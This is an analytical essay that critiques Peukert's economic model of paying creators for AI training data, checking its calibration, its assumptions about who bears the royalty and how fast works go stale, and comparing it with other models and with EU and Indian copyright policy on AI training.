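In the model, what AI is worth to its users, *A*, depends on how many works developers can train on and how fresh those works are:

*A* = *σ*ᵞ · *S* · *μ*ᵐ, where *μ* is *F*/(*λS*) or 1, whichever is smaller.

*S* is the stock of existing works, *σ* the share of them that the law lets developers use, *F* the number of new works each month, and *λ* the share of the stock that goes stale each month. If 1,000 works exist and 15 go stale every month, 15 new ones a month keep the AI as useful as before, and *μ* is 1. If creators make only 12 a month, *μ* is 0.8. The exponents *γ* and *m* set how much missing works and lost freshness matter.

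Users buy less AI when its price *p* rises, following *p* = *A* − *BQ*, where *Q* is the quantity they buy and *B* is a constant. The firm pays creators a share *r* of its revenue. A conduct parameter *κ*, between 0 and 1, stands for how competitive the AI market is, with 1 the most competitive. Price and quantity are then

*p* = (1 − *κ*)*A*/(1 − *κr*) and *Q* = *κ*(1 − *r*)*A*/((1 − *κr*)*B*).

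In Peukert's model, AI discourages some creators if they aren't paid, and the flow of new works drops. Royalties, after a deduction for running the system, pay for the works that would otherwise be missing. Once the flow is back to *λS*, a higher royalty can't make the AI any more up to date and only raises the price. The best royalty is therefore the lowest one that restores the flow.

Peukert uses this to compare four rules. An exception doesn't fund the flow, and an exception with an opt-out also lowers *σ*. A licensing market and a statutory licence both fund the flow, but the market can lower *σ* much further than an opt-out does, while the statutory licence keeps it at 1.

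To quantify this, Peukert uses an American experiment in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis offered people money to give up AI. The participants' answers imply that access is worth $97 billion a year to American users beyond what they pay. The results are also in American dollars.

| Rule | Total benefit per year | Royalties as a share of AI sales |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion | About half |
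| Licensing market, equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion | About 97% |
| Exception | $79.8 billion | None |
| Exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion | None |

Peukert's totals imply royalties of about $2.4 billion under the statutory licence, because overhead is 10% of royalties and comes to $243 million. AI firms keep $2.3 billion. Peukert calls the royalty modest, but in the model it doubles the price of AI. The increase matters little to users, because AI is worth far more to them than it costs.

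Peukert warns that the simulations are "stylised illustrations", not policy advice, but he still recommends statutory licensing as the default and cites its $14 billion advantage over a licensing market.

### Who pays the royalty

Peukert concludes that users would bear most of the cost of the royalty and AI firms little of it. This conclusion depends almost entirely on *κ*. The table applies his formulas to a 5% royalty, with *A* and *B* both set to 1.

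| Conduct parameter | Price before and after | Users lose | AI firm loses | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500, 0.513 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 0.8 | 0.200, 0.208 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.988 | 0.0120, 0.0126 | 0.0006 | 0.00002 | 0.0006 |

When *κ* is 0.5, the firm charges what a monopolist would and bears two thirds of the loss. The firm and its users split the loss equally when *κ* is 2/3, and users bear two thirds of it when *κ* is 0.8. Peukert sets *κ* at 0.988, where users bear about 98%.

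This is because, in the formulas, a royalty reduces users' consumer surplus and the firm's profit by the same percentage, so whoever gains most from AI also loses most. Peukert chose 0.988 to fit consumer surplus of $97 billion and American AI revenue of about $2.25 billion, which he estimated from OpenAI's worldwide sales. Users therefore bear about 98% of the loss. He also quotes industry revenue of $7 billion, which would put the users' share at 93%.

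So the conclusion that users pay depends on how little they were paying in 2025. Developers were offering free versions to win customers, which would keep revenue low even in a market with few firms. If American revenue grew to $48.5 billion while consumer surplus stayed at $97 billion, *κ* would be 0.8 and firms would bear a third of the burden. A royalty that raised $2.4 billion would then be about 5% of sales instead of half.

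The price formula also has a problem. In the model, AI costs nothing to supply, and the firm keeps 95% of its sales revenue. A monopolist with no costs maximizes profit by maximizing revenue, and the price that does this is the same with or without a royalty. The price would stay at 0.500, and the firm would bear the whole cost of the royalty. Real AI systems cost money to run, so a royalty gives a firm some reason to raise its price, but the size of the increase depends on running costs, which the model leaves out.

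### What the ranking depends on

The exception's shortfall comes mainly from Peukert's assumption that new works fall by 21.4% if creators get nothing. He sets *m* at 0.5, and benefits in the model rise with the square of *A*, so benefits also fall by 21.4%. AI would be worth about $101.5 billion a year with a full flow of new works and no royalty, and 78.6% of that is the $79.8 billion in the table.

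The 21.4% is the further fall in Unsplash uploads after August 2022. Using the 37–38% average fall instead would make the case for payment much stronger. If the near-zero result of the plain Poisson model were used, a royalty would have no lost uploads to restore, and the exception would rank first.

Peukert also overstates this evidence in his summary, where he writes that when creators learn that AI developers train on their works, "they reduce output afterwards". In the main text he rightly concludes only that AI can change how much people create, and admits that the motive is unknown. The model depends on the stronger claim because it assumes that money would reverse the fall. If the Unsplash photographers were mostly withholding pictures they had already taken, a fee would have had to overcome their objection to sharing rather than cover the cost of taking more.

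The figure for what it costs to restore the flow is weaker still. Peukert starts from an estimate that a song cost $1.14 to produce in 2011, or $1.64 in 2025 money, which can't be the full cost of recording one. The model also has no count of works. Its formula makes *S* equal to *A* when every work is available and fresh, so the stock becomes 404, the figure for how much users value AI. The cost of the missing works is then

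1.64 × 0.015 × 404 × 0.214 = 2.1,

which is close to the $2.2 billion that Peukert reports and seems to be where it comes from. But 0.015 is the share of works that go stale in a month, while the benefits are for a year. Twelve months of missing works would cost about $26 billion, more than the $22 billion a year that they add to the value of AI. On that reading, an exception would beat the statutory licence. Neither figure estimates what real creators would need.

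The licensing market comes second to the statutory licence in Peukert's simulation because creators bargain their way to about 97% of AI sales, which raises the price until many users give up AI. Peukert's summary attributes the result to clearance costs and missing works. But his totals imply that AI is worth as much to users in the simulated market as under the statutory licence, so nearly all owners must have signed up. Actual deals, such as OpenAI's with News Corp, cost developers a tiny fraction of that 97%.

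The opt-out does badly partly because Peukert sets *γ* at 2.88, which makes an AI trained on half of all works worth 86% less than one trained on all of them. That is hard to reconcile with his own review of the evidence, which finds that extra data improves AI by less and less, or with the Common Pile models, which did well on open text alone.

### Getting the fee wrong

Peukert argues that an authority should err towards a high fee. If the royalty is too high by *ε*, he calculates a loss of

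(*A*²/2*B*) · |*g*″(*r*)| · *ε*²,

where *g*″ measures how sharply the benefits of AI curve as the royalty rises. Doubling the error quadruples the loss. A royalty that is too low leaves works unmade, and the loss grows in direct proportion to the error.

In his calibration, setting the rate too low costs society far more than setting it too high. Taking 41% of sales instead of 51% would cost about $7 billion a year, whereas taking 61% would cost roughly $0.15 billion. The loss from the higher rate isn't purely quadratic, because the collecting body's costs rise with the money it handles, but it is still small. The simulated licensing market is in effect a licence with a 97% royalty, so the authority could set nearly any fee above 51% and still do better than that market.

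I would not give this tolerance much weight, because it depends on AI being nearly free. Peukert says the margin narrows in concentrated markets, where prices are already high. The model also assumes that developers improve their systems at the same pace whatever the royalty. He thinks only extreme effects on innovation would change the ranking, but a royalty that takes half of a developer's sales would severely test the assumption of a constant pace.

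### How fast works go stale

Peukert's most striking evidence on freshness comes from a field experiment on news recommendation that he ran with colleagues. Personalised recommendations lost all their advantage after a day and a half without new data. But that data recorded what each reader had clicked on. The result shows that a reader's interests change quickly, but it is weak evidence of how long an article or a novel remains useful for training. Peukert also notes that click records may fall largely outside copyright.

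He estimates that training data for language models loses half its usefulness in three to five years, because models trained on data up to 2019 were still useful for general tasks in 2025. For scientific papers, he uses citations to estimate a half-life of five to ten years. His default decay rate of 1.5% a month gives a half-life of almost four years.

A slightly longer half-life would remove the case for payment under Peukert's own formula. New uploads were adding about 1.4% a month to Unsplash's collection, and after a 21.4% fall they would still add 1.1%. If the half-life is about five years or more, that is enough to replace what goes stale, and the AI would keep its full value without a royalty. News probably goes stale much faster than that, and fiction much more slowly, so using one half-life for all works hides the cases where payment would matter most.

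Developers could also use AI to generate new training data. Peukert doubts that this can replace human work, because models recombine their training data and can deteriorate when trained on their own output (model collapse). This doubt is weaker where a computer can check the result, as when a developer runs a program written by a model and keeps it only if it works. No similar test exists for the quality of a short story, and a model can't accurately report what happened in a courtroom yesterday without outside information.

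### How creators respond to pay

A royalty can restore the flow of new work only if creators produce more when they earn more. Peukert cites the cultural economist Ruth Towse, who found in 1996 that artists spend more time on art when they expect more income from it. He also cites evidence that payment can crowd out other motives, though most of it concerns volunteering, civic duty and blood donation. These studies make it likely that pay has some effect, but they don't show how large it is.

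Reversing a fall of 21.4% means raising output by 27%. The rise in income needed to do that depends heavily on how strongly creators respond to income. If they responded as Indian film producers did, with an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, their income would have to rise by 41% to 62%. With an elasticity of 0.2, it would have to more than triple. Peukert's model avoids this problem by assuming that creators can produce more at a nearly constant cost, so every dollar that reaches them turns into more work.

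The model also assumes that royalties go only to works that creators would not otherwise have made, but no collecting body can identify those works. If an illustrator draws eleven pictures in a year, nobody knows which one was drawn because of the fee, so the fee has to be paid on all eleven. Paying the same rate for every new work would cost about $10 billion instead of $2.2 billion, which is over four times what AI firms earn in the calibration. Including old works would cost even more without leading to any new ones. A fee limited to new works would therefore fit Peukert's argument best, and he says that a statutory licence could apply only to future works.

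### What reaches creators

Peukert deducts 10% for administration, the average for 19 of the 163 collecting societies he identified in the European Union. Most of the 19 are large music and photocopying societies in western Europe, with decades of practice and good records. A new body that had to pay bloggers and amateur photographers would probably cost more to run.

He says an advantage of statutory licensing is that nobody needs to identify the owners. That is true when a developer copies a work, but the collecting body has to find the owner before it can pay them. Divided ownership would make this harder, and the number of songwriters and publishers per song has tripled in 60 years.

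The publisher may also take a share after the collecting body has taken its own. Towse's studies led her to suspect that the business side of the cultural industries gets most of the benefit of copyright. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) adds that authors who have transferred their rights may get no extra payment when the new owner licenses the work. If a developer pays $100, the collecting body keeps $10, and the publisher takes half the rest, then the author receives $45, whereas Peukert's model would count $90.

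The publisher's $45 may still encourage new work, since publishers and film producers decide whether many works get made, but it does little for a novelist deciding whether to write another book. A law could reserve a share of the payment for authors, as some recent proposals do.

### Models that reach different conclusions

Peukert assumes that royalties replace lost incentives and don't affect creators' ordinary sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells both creators' pictures and AI pictures from a model trained on them. Creators who leave take their training data with them. If the platform doesn't pay for the data, it has to keep the weaker creators' sales high enough that they stay, so it holds down the price of their pictures. Once it pays for the data, it can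 raise that price and let their customers switch to AI pictures.

Their formulas give the following results for one possible market with 1,000 customers and two photographers, who keep 40% of their sales. The platform pays for data by splitting 40% of its AI revenue equally between them.

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the weaker photographer | 100 | 0 |
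| Customers of the stronger photographer | 300 | 25 |
| Customers who choose AI pictures | 600 | 975 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $2,000 | $14,625 |
| Stronger photographer's income | $6,000 | $15,400 |
| Platform's income | $57,000 | $45,000 |
| Consumer surplus | $5,000 | About $30 |

Both photographers earn more, although almost nobody buys their pictures. The AI is equally good and costs $75 a picture in both cases, so customers switch to it only because the platform can now raise the photographers' price from $50 to $77.50. Total benefits rise because AI pictures match customers' tastes better, but customers lose nearly all their consumer surplus.

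The result doesn't carry over directly to a company that trains on the open web. If an illustrator quits, the company still has the pictures it copied, so it never had a reason to protect the illustrator's sales. The result does show that, if the goal is to protect creators' income, a fall in sales of human work would not prove that a payment scheme had failed. The same scheme could be a disaster for people who want human work to have an audience.

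*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with Peukert about bargaining power. Dai and colleagues expect a dominant AI firm to pay creators too little even if licences cost nothing to arrange, and to underpay the most original creators by the most, because the firm prefers representative data. They propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to their contribution, but they assume that it has full information and acts faithfully. Judging by existing deals, their account fits individual creators better, since few have been offered anything. Peukert's worry that owners will demand too much fits the record companies, which face a handful of buyers and own most of what those buyers want.

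Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, would let developers train on everything and compensate owners only for proven losses. In the model, an AI system sometimes reproduces a work for users who would otherwise have bought it, and nobody knows in advance which works will lose sales. Owners whose loss passes a threshold could sue for lost profits. If this cut a book's earnings from $100 to $70, its owner could recover the other $30. Gans shows that this rule gives creators a stronger incentive than no copyright would, and gives developers a stronger incentive to train than ordinary copyright would.

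Creators would have difficulty proving their losses. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* couldn't show that Llama had reduced their sales, and a novelist who had lost $300 wouldn't hire an expert to establish the loss. Gans's scheme also covers only the reproduction of a creator's own work, so it would give nothing to a romance writer whose readers had moved to new AI-generated novels.

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, come closest to supporting Peukert, but only where plenty of unused data exists, as they think it does for video. In that case, letting developers train for free benefits everybody. Where developers have used up most of the data, as with text, they depend on new work, and free training can slow AI development by discouraging the people who produce that work. The effect also depends on how much copyright protection AI output gets. When it gets little, free training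 still helps, because creators have less reason to switch to AI.

Yang and Zhang assume that only human work improves an AI model, so their analysis may overstate the need for human creators. It still suggests that an authority might set the fee separately for each type of work, and at zero for some, which Peukert's single royalty doesn't allow.

### Where compulsory payment stands

The European Parliament has not endorsed Peukert's licence. Its resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, cites a legal study by Nicola Lucchi that recommends mandatory payment through collecting societies, and doesn't list Peukert's study among its sources. The resolution warns that competition from AI may lead creators to disengage, and says that EU rules need to apply to every provider selling in Europe, wherever it trains its models. Members adopted it by 460 votes to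 71, according to the Parliament's summary, which calls current law insufficient for licensing work to AI developers.

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes the resolution as a call to make voluntary licensing easier. The Commission promised to explore measures that would help owners and developers agree licences, and it is reviewing the 2019 directive that contains the opt-out. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that in September the Commission opened a consultation that covers the use of copyrighted work in AI, with a deadline of 3 November.

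On the day the consultation closed, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice published an opinion on whether the exception for text and data mining covers the training of language models. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, finds that such training does not conflict with owners' normal use of their works or harm the owners unreasonably. The question was hypothetical in that case, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. If the judges agree with him when the question does arise, developers in Europe will be able to train without paying on work whose owners have not reserved their rights, unless new legislation requires payment.

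The most developed proposal for such legislation is *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), published in November by the think tank Open Future. It would charge companies a percentage of their EU revenue from selling access to models trained on publicly available content. In return, owners could no longer opt that content out of training, although they could still put it behind a paywall and license it. The charge would not apply to models released under open-source licences until somebody sold access to them.

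Like Australia's charge on platforms, this one depends on local revenue, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training elsewhere. Creators and other owners would get most of the money, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters would also get a fixed share. But the proposal has no provision for paying more for new works than for old ones, so much of the money could be a windfall in Peukert's terms.

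Open Future follows the French developer Mistral, which called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. A developer may prefer a predictable charge to lawsuits and unreadable opt-outs, especially if its larger American rivals have to pay it as well. Creative Commons also supports a levy, but its response to the Commission, *Key Issues* (2026), proposes a fund for open information that would not give individual owners a right to payment.

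In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's government proposed a plan closer to Peukert's, with a mandatory licence for training on any work that a developer can lawfully access. Copyright owners couldn't refuse, and developers would pay a share of their revenue to a single collecting body at rates that government appointees would set. If India adopts the plan, the collecting body could supply some of the evidence Peukert lacks. It could pay writers in some languages a year earlier than writers in others, and compare how many new books each group publishes.
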